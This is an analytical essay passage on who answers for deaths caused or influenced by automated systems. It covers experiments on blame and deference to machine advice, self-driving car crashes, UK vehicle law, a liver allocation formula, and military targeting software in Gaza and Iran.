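Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, based an experiment on Sparrow's example of the surrendering soldiers. Their 307 participants in the United States, Japan and Germany read about General Smith, who sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory. The pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. About half the participants read that the pilot was an experienced man called Woods, and the rest read that it was an autonomous system called EMEX2. All participants rated the moral responsibility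 of the pilot and the general from 1 to 7.

Participants thought the bombing equally wrong in both versions. They held the robot less responsible than the human pilot, but its average responsibility rating was still above the middle of the scale in the United States and Germany. They held the general more responsible for sending the robot than for sending the human pilot. The difference was 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations across the three countries, so a typical reader of the robot version held the general more responsible than about three-quarters of those who read the human version did.

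The general's rating was still below that of a human pilot who dropped the bomb himself. In this experiment and the Zurich one, people were hardest on someone who did wrong personally, easier on someone who left it to a machine or a die, and easiest on someone who left it to another person. An officer may therefore be blamed less for a war crime if a human subordinate commits it than if a robot does. But the pilot knowingly committed the crime, and people might judge the general differently if it had been an honest mistake.

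The average rating for the general and the pilot together was about the same in both versions. Participants still assigned responsibility, but some of it went to a machine that nobody can usefully punish. The result therefore bears on premise 3 as well as premise 4. Even if algorithms cannot answer for killings, the public may blame them, and officials could take advantage of that.

Kneer and Christen see their findings as support for Danaher's retribution gap, but they asked participants about responsibility, not about a wish to punish. Someone can think a general bears much of the responsibility and still not want him in prison. The ratings also cannot show whether participants were right to blame him, which is where Simpson and Müller disagree with Sparrow.

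### Acting under orders and on advice

Pilots, analysts and operators may also feel less responsible than outsiders think they are. Researchers noticed something similar in people who obey orders long before they studied machines. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (Caspar, Christensen and colleagues, 2016), an experimenter either ordered volunteers to harm another participant or let them choose freely.

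Asking people who obeyed orders how responsible they feel is unreliable, because they have a motive to deny responsibility. So in their 2016 experiments, Caspar and colleagues also used an indirect measure. When people press a key and something follows, they tend to perceive the delay as shorter if they acted voluntarily. *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, a later experiment, describes this as a sign of the sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of an action. Orders weakened the effect in the 2016 experiments, so volunteers who obeyed may have been partly sincere if they said the act did not feel like their own.

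*Only giving orders?*, a 2018 follow-up, replicated this result. In one of its experiments, volunteers who gave the orders also had a weaker sense of agency than volunteers who acted freely. If the same is true in an army, an officer who orders a killing and the soldier who carries it out could each feel that it was mainly the other's doing. The study did not involve algorithms, so a critic of automation has to show that they make this worse.

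The best evidence on felt responsibility comes from the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack when civilians might be at risk. They received aggressive or cautious advice from an AI, which influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases. The cadets reported feeling less responsible with either kind of advice. These reports did not match an indirect measure of agency, which rose in the difficult cases.

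Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, tested 36 cadets and officers on a similar task. After each decision, participants rated their responsibility from −100 to 100. The average was 75.2 without AI advice and 69.1 with it. It was also slightly lower with 4 seconds to decide than with 15. Fifteen seconds is close to the shortest approval times reported from recent wars.

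These effects were statistically significant but small. The AI advice moved the average by about 6 points on a 200-point scale, and participants still felt largely responsible. Salatino and colleagues did not report that the advice affected how often participants attacked. Feier and colleagues mention an earlier economic experiment by Strobel and Kirchkamp, who found no significant difference in guilt between people who shared a decision with a machine and people who shared it with another person. So there is little evidence that machines reduce felt responsibility more than human colleagues do.

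There is stronger evidence that people defer to a machine they have no good reason to trust. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which volunteers saw eight aerial images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteers had to say which it had been. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

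In the first experiment, with 135 participants in a laboratory, people changed their answer 58.3% of the time when the robot gave a different one, and their accuracy in those trials fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In the second, with 423 participants online, they did so 67.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their answer 65.1% of the time even when a plain machine gave its answers in a text box.

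Volunteers had some reason to defer to the robot. Suppose a volunteer is right 65% of the time and believes that the robot is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the volunteer would expect only the robot to be right in 28% of trials and only the volunteer to be right in 13%, so it makes sense to side with the robot when they disagree. The volunteer would also expect to disagree with the robot in 41% of trials, or about five out of 12. The actual number was about six, which gave little sign that the robot was guessing.

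So the volunteers' mistake was mostly in what they believed about the robot. They rated it better at the task than themselves, although it had told them it was fallible and they had not seen its record. An army could correct this belief by testing its software and telling operators how often it is wrong, which the Patriot crews' training failed to do.

For premise 4, the volunteers' confidence matters as much as their accuracy. In the first experiment, those who switched to the robot's answer were about 49% confident before it spoke and 48% confident afterwards. A person approved every strike, but if an inquiry had asked these volunteers why they fired, many could have said little more than that the robot had told them to. However, volunteers were more reluctant to change their answer from civilians to enemies than from enemies to civilians.

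Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task did not resemble real military targeting. They also had no comparison group with a human adviser, so a person who guessed confidently might have had just as much influence. In a doctoral thesis, Wolff found that AI and human advice swayed people's choices in moral dilemmas to about the same extent.

Soldiers may also be more sceptical than students. *Robots in the moral loop* describes American military cadets who trained with either a robot adviser or a human one before facing a dilemma in which lives were at risk. No one in the robot group mentioned following the robot blindly, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But people do not always notice how much advice has influenced them. The cadets were resisting moral advice, whereas the volunteers in the missile task deferred on a question of fact. Decision-support systems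 are mostly used for questions of fact, such as whether a building is a weapons store, so the cadets' scepticism may offer less protection than it seems to.

### Why an hour is too short

According to premise 5, repeated delegation will weaken the general expectation that someone answers for a killing. The closest experimental test is a version of the Zurich game in which 96 students played ten rounds. Bartling and Fischbacher found no trend in the punishments. Students harmed by an unfair choice kept punishing the person who made it and mostly sparing the one who had delegated it. But the share of decisions that students delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five, as they learned that they could avoid punishment by delegating.

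The session lasted about 75 minutes, the delegates were human, and each round grouped the students at random. In an army, people work together for years and care about promotion. That could make delegation more tempting, because an officer who avoids blame may be promoted and teach others to do the same. It could also make delegation riskier, because colleagues remember who avoided blame. In the games, the people who decided on punishment were the ones who had lost money, whereas a general reviewing a strike belongs to the organisation that carried it out and may want the matter closed.

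Experience might also change how people treat advice. The volunteers in the missile task never learned which answers were right. Operators who found out might come to distrust a bad system within weeks, but an air force often cannot find out whom it has killed. The cadets' slightly lower sense of responsibility could fade as the software became familiar, or grow as they forgot what deciding alone was like. A single session cannot show which would happen.

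A longer experiment could test part of premise 5. One group would delegate decisions to a machine for several months while another made the same decisions themselves. Both groups would then judge a harmful act by a person who had used no machine. If the first group demanded less of an explanation or punished the person less, its habits would have carried over to judging people who act without machines, as the erosion claim predicts. None of the experiments above included such a test. Even a clear result would apply only to individuals, but an air force's accountability also depends on whether investigators can get the files and whether a prosecutor is free to bring charges.

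## Deaths and automated decisions in civilian life: cars and organ transplants, from 2018

Cars and organ transplants test whether institutions can keep people answerable for automated life-and-death decisions better than laboratory games or military cases do, because the people at risk are citizens who can sue, vote and complain to newspapers. Laboratory games involve no prosecutors or regulators, and armies mostly investigate themselves.

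### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it kept predicting that she would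 stay still or travel along the next lane.

The software detected that Herzberg was in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had worried about false alarms, so they had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, and it gave Vasquez no warning during that second. By then it was too late to avoid the collision, and the engineers had not let the software brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The car sounded an alert, began to slow gently and hit Herzberg at 39 mph. By a rough calculation, the car would have reached her at under 20 mph if the brakes had taken effect as soon as the software detected the danger, at the maximum force it allowed.

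Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or soften the impact, and it named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had contributed. The company had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it, and had cut the test crew from two people to one. It had a camera pointing at each operator but rarely checked the footage. Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing were also contributing factors.

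In 2019 Arizona prosecutors said they found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A year later Vasquez faced a charge of negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison, according to Scripps News. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reported a sentence of three years' supervised probation.

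Uber settled with Herzberg's family within weeks of her death, for an undisclosed sum. METRO Magazine's *NTSB releases preliminary report on fatal Uber self-driving car crash* (2018) noted that Uber also closed its Arizona test programme. In 2020 it sold its self-driving division to a competitor, Aurora. The company lost money and eventually the project, but none of its managers faced a charge. Because Uber settled and Vasquez pleaded guilty, no jury heard the evidence about either of them.

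Uber did have to explain itself to the NTSB, which received a full set of data from the company and published its findings. The NTSB obtained the best explanation of the crash, but it does not assign blame and could only make recommendations. American law also keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Prosecutors could impose consequences, but they pursued only the person in the driver's seat.

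### The moral crumple zone

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that human operators can do something similar for technology. A moral crumple zone forms when people blame an operator who had only limited control over an automated system, which protects the reputation of the system and its builders. The person blamed is often the wrong one, or only one of several who share responsibility, whereas an accountability sink, like the rule that sent the squirrels at Schiphol to the shredder, leaves nobody to blame.

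One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A jammed valve was letting cooling water escape, but the operators believed there was too much water and shut off the pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had left a faulty filter system running for weeks.

In 2009 an Air France jet crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and the pilots had misjudged what was happening. Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the parts, but not yet on that aircraft. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so by that standard only the pilot could have failed.

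Sometimes the machine is blamed instead of the operator. The press blamed the computer for the Therac-25 radiotherapy overdoses, and Elish suggests two reasons. Investigators had spent months on the causes before the public heard about the overdoses, and the technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned. Crumple zones are more likely when an accident makes the news immediately and someone present seems to have had a chance to prevent it. In Tempe, television stations were soon replaying video of Vasquez looking down, and the police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault.

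Vasquez fits Elish's description only partly. She had agreed to watch the road and could probably have saved Herzberg by doing so, which makes her more blameworthy than the operators at Three Mile Island, who had misleading instruments. But Uber had asked her to stay alert for hours while supervising a machine that seldom requires intervention, which people do badly. The NTSB described her long distraction as a typical effect of such work. Blaming Vasquez does not reduce anyone else's blame, and Schieman makes the same point about Private Green's superiors. Prosecuting only her is unfair. It also weakens deterrence, because a company that expects prosecutors to stop at the operator has less reason to pay for a second operator.

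### A jury divides the blame

Elish quotes Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, saying in 2015 that drivers could almost take their hands off the wheel when using the company's steering software, but that this was "not a case of abdicating responsibility". In 2025 a federal jury in Miami had to decide how far that was true of a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he dropped his phone. While he was looking for it, the car ran through a junction and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22 and standing nearby, and badly injured her boyfriend.

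Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault, partly because he had his foot on the accelerator. In August 2025 the jury found him 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, with Tesla responsible for about $43 million, and ordered the company to pay another $200 million as punishment. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. By comparison, the United States settled the Iran Air case for about $213,000 per person killed.

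The verdict shows that a court can blame a distracted driver without excusing the company that designed the system he relied on. It also depended on evidence the family had to fight for. Tesla had said it could not find some of the crash data, and an expert for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer. State secrecy kept Nathan White's widow from obtaining such evidence in her suit over the Patriot shootdown.

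### Moving responsibility out of the driver's seat

Six years after the crash in Florida, a jury decided who was responsible. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle much of that question before a car goes on the road. The government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which will usually be the company behind the car or its software. The entity must be reputable and financially sound, and it has general responsibility for keeping the car up to standard. A public register will list its name.

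The Act calls the person in the driver's seat the user-in-charge. While the car drives itself, this person is not criminally liable for how it drives. The immunity ends if the car signals the user to take over and the time allowed runs out. A user can also commit an offence by switching on the self-driving system in a car that is obviously in a dangerous state. If a car has no user-in-charge, as with a robotaxi, a licensed operator has to detect and deal with problems during the journey.

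Unlike war-crimes prosecutors, the British government will not have to prove anyone's intent. A car commits a "traffic infraction" if a human driver who did the same thing would commit an offence, assuming nothing could be proved about that driver's state of mind. The government can then order the company to correct the fault, compensate road users or pay a penalty, and can suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation.

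These sanctions are civil, even when the infraction kills someone. The Act's prison sentences for companies' managers are for offences involving safety information. A company commits a crime if it gives the government false or misleading safety information or withholds information it has to provide. The manager it has nominated to answer for that information also commits a crime, unless he can prove that he took all reasonable precautions. The maximum sentence is five years, or 14 if somebody dies or is seriously injured in the kind of incident that accurate information would have warned about.

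A company that reported its car's weaknesses honestly would be safe from those charges after a death, although prosecutors could still consider corporate manslaughter, which requires a gross failure by management. This gives companies a strong reason to disclose what they know. But the approach has a limit. In the case of the commander with the 2% error rate, everyone in his air force could have known the rate and the family would still have died.

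The Act also gives up some chances to punish people in order to learn why crashes happen. Government inspectors will investigate crashes to find their causes, not to establish blame. Ministers can require a company's employees to answer questions, but prosecutors cannot use the answers against the person who gave them, except in cases such as those about safety information. The Los Angeles air traffic controller's openness after the 1991 collision is a good argument for such rules.

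This law would not have given Vasquez or McGee immunity, because it protects only people in cars that nobody has to monitor. A manufacturer could therefore leave the driver responsible by selling its system as driver assistance and never applying for authorisation.

Most of the Act is not yet in force. The government cannot authorise any car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, announced in June that the government was consulting on a draft. The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, reports that full implementation is expected in the second half of 2027.

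Permits for driverless passenger services have been available since May 2026. However, Digital Policy Alert's entry on Part 5 of the Act records that the section on civil sanctions for breaking the permit rules did not take effect with the rest. The government issues the permits, but Transport for London must consent to any service in the capital, according to the London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). The city's first robotaxis were instead licensed as ordinary private hire vehicles, which must have a human driver, as Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*. That driver does not yet have the protection that the Act provides for.

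### Who gets the next liver

Software also ranks patients for donated organs, which affects who lives. In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in Britain, introduced a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score for many of the livers it offers to adults. Previously, doctors at a transplant centre usually chose among their own patients. Now a computer ranks patients nationwide, although separate rules put the most urgent cases, such as sudden liver failure, first.

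When a liver becomes available, the formula uses details such as age, diagnosis and blood tests to predict how much of the next five years each suitable patient would live through without a transplant, and how much with this particular liver. The score is the difference between the two, and the patient with the highest score comes first.

Suppose that two patients need the same liver and that, for simplicity, the doctors know exactly how long each would live.

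| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 3 years | 1 year |
| Survival with a transplant | 30 years | 10 years |
| Years gained over a lifetime | 27 | 9 |
| Years gained within the next five | 2 | 4 |

The younger patient would gain three times as many years, but her score is half as high. Over a ten-year period she would still score lower, with 7 against the older patient's 9. She would come first only if the period were longer than 12 years.

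The younger patient scores lower partly because the formula expects her to survive longer without a transplant, and partly because the five-year limit excludes most of what she would gain from one. If both patients had one year left without a transplant, they would each score 4, even with the limit. A reasonable argument for treating the older patient first is that he will die soon without a transplant, while she can wait for another liver. But when the next liver arrives, a different older patient may be ahead of her. A short period is also more practical, because nobody can reliably predict survival over 30 years.

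In November 2023 the Financial Times reported the case of Sarah Meredith, who was in her early thirties and waiting for a liver. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. A letter in The Lancet that year, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, had already questioned the formula's predictions for patients with cancer. In 2024 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and colleagues attributed young patients' disadvantage largely to the five-year limit. Outsiders could analyse the formula because NHS Blood and Transplant had published it.

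The organisation and its advisory group of liver specialists had to answer for the score. They defended it by saying that fewer patients were dying while they waited. The five-year limit was still in place at the end of 2024, so critics had received an explanation but not the change they wanted. It is not obvious that anyone deserved punishment, since the limit was a policy choice that people could give reasons for.

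The score is evidence against the simplest form of the erosion claim. Before 2018, a patient whom doctors passed over could ask them why, but she had no national formula to check their answer against. The formula made unfair patterns easier to find and made it clear whom to complain to. But a doctor who thinks the score is wrong for a particular patient cannot simply overrule it. Responsibility for the ranking has moved from the patient's doctors to a committee, much as it would in the hospital that could adopt Danaher's proposal and remain accountable.

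### What armies lack

The two civilian systems can be compared on four points. The entries for cars describe how the British scheme should work once the whole Act is in force.

| | Self-driving cars | Donated livers |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Safety principles are public, but the driving software is not | The formula is public |
| Named responsible body | The company on the register | NHS Blood and Transplant |
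| Route of appeal | Companies can appeal against sanctions, and victims can seek compensation | Doctors can take some cases to a national panel, and patients can complain |
| Power to change the system | Ministers can suspend or withdraw a car's authorisation | NHS Blood and Transplant can revise the formula |

The liver scheme has stronger published rules, because an outsider can recalculate a score but cannot work out from a set of safety principles why a car failed to brake. It also allows time to object, since a patient may wait for months, during which her doctors can argue her case, whereas a pedestrian cannot appeal before a car hits her. The national panel is a limited remedy, however, because it mainly considers patients who fall outside the normal criteria for joining the waiting list. The car scheme has stronger outside control, because the minister who can withdraw an authorisation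 does not work for the company.

Armies can retrain targeting software, tighten its criteria or stop using it, and a government can order them to. But usually nobody outside the government has the authority to make them do so. The laws of war are public, but the criteria and error rates of targeting systems seldom are. The state is responsible, but victims' relatives abroad rarely have a court that will hear their claim, and people on a target list cannot appeal before the strike.

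Some of these differences are hard to avoid. An enemy who knew the targeting criteria could evade them, and no army can invite objections from the people it is about to attack. But the risk of evasion is a much weaker reason to withhold the number of mistakes in past strikes or the name of the official who approved the software. An inspector from outside the armed forces could examine even the secret criteria without publishing them.

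## Wars with machine-selected targets: who answered for the deaths, from 2021

Outsiders can seldom force an army to explain a strike, so what the victims' relatives learn depends on what the army releases and what journalists find out. Two American strikes in Afghanistan give some idea of how much relatives could expect to learn when people chose the targets without targeting software.

### Two strikes run by people

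On 3 October 2015 an American gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz for about half an hour, killing 42 people. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity that ran it, had given the US military the hospital's coordinates. An American ground commander had asked the crew to attack a building a few hundred metres away that the Taliban had taken over. He gave the right coordinates, but the aircraft was circling farther out than usual and its sensors pointed at an empty field. The crew then looked for the nearest large building that fitted his description. About a minute before firing, they sent headquarters the coordinates of the building they had found, and nobody there noticed that it was a hospital on the no-strike list.

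President Obama apologised within days. Nearly seven months later, US Central Command published a redacted report of about 3,000 pages and said it had disciplined 16 people, including a general. The penalties ranged from counselling to removal from command, and Central Command kept the names secret. Nobody faced a criminal charge, because the crew had not known they were firing on a hospital. The military paid families about $6,000 for each death. The charity asked for an independent international inquiry, but the United States never agreed to one.

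On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Kabul, drone crews followed a white Toyota for about eight hours. A suicide bomber had killed about 180 people at the airport three days earlier, and analysts expected another attack. They mistook the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, for a terrorist and the water containers he was loading for explosives. Ahmadi worked for an American aid group. A missile killed him and nine members of his family, including seven children.

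General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first called the attack a "righteous strike". Reporters then retraced Ahmadi's day, and on 17 September General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, admitted the mistake and said he was fully responsible. An air force general who reviewed the strike blamed confirmation bias and poor communication but found no breach of the law. The Pentagon offered the family payments. In December the defence secretary decided not to punish anyone, and McKenzie kept his command until he retired. Dennis Thompson had warned that taking responsibility in this way tends to become a ritual.

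Central Command disciplined 16 people after one mistake and nobody after the other, although people chose the target both times. The crews behind the Kabul strike had hours to notice their error, so having more time to watch a target does not guarantee that people will assess it carefully.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers of a program called Lavender, which scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. The program used evidence such as phone contacts, and at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. The officers said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names, found about 90% correct, and then let officers act on the list. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

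Such a check could catch very few errors. If one name in ten was wrong, the list included about 3,700 people who were not militants, and every man among them would have passed. At 20 seconds a name, a single officer could have approved all 37,000 in about 26 eight-hour shifts. If investigators asked the officer why he had approved a particular man, he could say little except that the man was on the list.

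People still made the most important decisions. According to the officers, commanders could lengthen the list by lowering the score needed to be on it. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?*, which relies on +972's reporting, adds that officers were allowed to kill up to 20 civilians for each junior Hamas operative the system flagged.

That permission could cause far more deaths than the software's mistakes. Suppose officers attack 100 people from the list, ten of whom are not militants, and each attack kills the target and two bystanders. The attacks kill 210 civilians, made up of the ten misidentified men and 200 bystanders. A perfect list would have spared those ten men and the 20 bystanders who died with them, about 14% of the total. The other 180 died because somebody had decided their deaths were acceptable, and an inquiry could ask that person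 to justify the decision without knowing anything about the software.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It says it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It adds that analysts must independently check that each target is lawful, and that it does not attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive. It has been more open about Gospel, which recommends buildings to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said such a system produced 100 targets a day in 2021, whereas analysts had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza.

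The six insiders' accounts agree, which makes them fairly good evidence, but readers cannot question anonymous sources. The army has not published the list or any record of how long officers spent reviewing each name. A family in Gaza has no way to find out whether Lavender marked its relative.

Families have learned little more from official investigations. In 2025 the British research group Action on Armed Violence examined 52 cases of alleged wrongdoing in Gaza and the West Bank that the Israeli military had said it would investigate. It found that 88% were unresolved or had ended without a finding of fault, and that one had led to a prison sentence. The International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister in 2024, but the charges did not depend on how any software worked.

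The same army acted quickly after its drones killed seven workers for the charity World Central Kitchen, six of them foreigners, on 1 April 2024. Officers had mistaken people in the convoy for gunmen. Within four days the army had explained the error, dismissed two officers and reprimanded three commanders. The speed seems more likely to have come from pressure by the foreigners' governments, which were friendly to Israel and demanded answers, than from the way the target was chosen. A critic of automation could still cite the contrast with strikes that used Lavender, since nobody has suggested that it chose the convoy.

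### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. They had help from the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and suggested the direction of attack and the munitions.

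That morning at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Teachers had been phoning parents to collect their children, because bombs were already falling on Tehran. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that the research group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils.

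The building had been part of a Revolutionary Guard base until the Iranians fenced it off and turned it into a school more than a decade ago. An American intelligence database still listed it as part of the base. One analyst had noticed the change in 2019, but according to The Decoder, which cites the Los Angeles Times, the people choosing targets never saw the analyst's note because the military's systems were not connected. The Pentagon's no-strike list was also out of date. A former official told the Associated Press that work on updating it had stopped when Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, cut the office responsible.

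The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* describes alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform that prompted users to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders had ignored the alerts for the sake of "expediency".

These are failures to update and check information, not software errors, and a planner with a paper copy of the same database could have chosen the same building. A software error would be a program misreading a correct record, or mistaking a school for a barracks in a recent photograph. Maven can make the second kind of mistake. According to Pentagon figures from 2024 cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. But nothing published so far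 shows that it misread an image of the school.

In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that the early suspicion of AI had been wrong. By October this was less certain. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a Bloomberg story that investigators had blamed flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI. It is unclear what they meant by overreliance. The commanders did not follow everything on their screens, or they would have obeyed the alerts. Perhaps they assumed that a system combining so many sources had already checked them, or perhaps it gave them so many targets that they stopped checking.

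A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, although many teams would have been working at once and could have prepared targets beforehand. If an analyst needs two hours to re-verify a site, fifty analysts could have checked 1,000 sites in a 40-hour week. The captain of the *Vincennes* had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The United States and Israel, however, chose the day this war began, so if they lacked time to check the targets, it was because they had decided not to take it. The senior commanders therefore seem to meet the usual conditions for blame, whatever the software did.

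### An inquiry that nobody outside can read

Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the military's first assessments indicated within a week that the United States was responsible for the strike. In March the military opened a formal investigation, which Michigan Public (2026) said would include interviews with planners, commanders and the people who carried out the strike. The investigation was led by a general from outside Central Command, whom the Pentagon has not named. Lawmakers say Central Command has had a version of the report since April.

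Cohen's sources said that Central Command had restricted the interviews to a handful of officers and had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows a notable strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the failures went back years and needed more study. That is a reasonable explanation for some delay, but one source said that the review and the investigation could have run at the same time, and that Pentagon leaders feared a repeat of 2025, when such a review contradicted President Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. The director of the agency that wrote the 2025 review lost his job.

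Trump said in March that Iran had hit the school. ProPublica noted that he gave no evidence, and that a video of the attack showed a Tomahawk missile, which, of the countries fighting, only the United States was known to have. In July he acknowledged that an American mistake was possible but doubted that anyone could ever say what had happened. In October, Bloomberg reported that the findings had been almost ready for months and that Hegseth's advisers meant to hold them until after the midterm elections on 3 November. O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November.

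Investigators working for the UN Human Rights Council did publish their conclusions, finding "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. They concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a missile that had missed the base next door. They also found that American forces had been reckless, according to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). The White House and State Department rejected the report, which has no legal force. The investigators identified a responsible state, but the relatives still do not know which commander dismissed the alerts.

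### What the suppliers knew

Maven included Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These descriptions may not differ much, because a point of interest that commanders then bomb is much like a suggested target. Neither report establishes whether Claude had anything to do with the school.

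Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault in the strike, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

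Palantir's statement fits what journalists have learned about the database, but the lack of public evidence means little while the Pentagon withholds its report. Amodei's first point is true of every decision-support system and does not show whether the human had time to check. His second is more troubling. Like a drug company that never hears about side effects, a software company that never hears about wrongful deaths cannot tell whether its product meets a safety standard, correct a fault or warn other customers.

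Secrecy fairly excuses a supplier for not knowing about one strike, but it is a weaker excuse for selling the software on terms that made such ignorance likely. A company could require the army to report wrongful deaths in which its product had a part, though it might lose the contract to a competitor that asked for less. Customers may also begin to ask for more civilian protection. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes a new emphasis on it at Palantir, and Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely request such features and so don't get them.

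### Drones that nobody was steering

In Gaza and Iran, a person at least nominally approved each target. In a test near Bakhmut in 2024, Ukraine sent a swarm of ten drones into a selected area, where they identified targets by themselves and killed at least two Russian soldiers. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks the test was probably the first time autonomous drones had killed anyone, although the UN panel on Libya had raised the possibility of an earlier case.

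A commander who knows this cannot claim that the weapon surprised him. He has decided that everyone in the area may die, much as he would by ordering an artillery barrage, and he must be sure beforehand that no civilians are there. So the test doesn't raise Sparrow's problem of a machine whose choices displace the commander's. Artillery also cannot spare a soldier who surrenders after the order to fire. A drone that could recognise his surrender would be an improvement, but published accounts do not suggest that these drones could. The dead were apparently lawful targets, so there may have been no wrong for an inquiry to examine.

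A Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. Forensic analysis showed that it had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended those deaths, and probably nobody did. But a petrol station is normally a civilian site, so the operators may have had no right to attack it, and they could foresee that burning propane might kill people nearby. An investigator could put both points to them without knowing what the drone's camera recorded. The machine's own failure was also in how it flew. A human pilot might have hit the same building, although one with a working video link would have had a chance to steer away.

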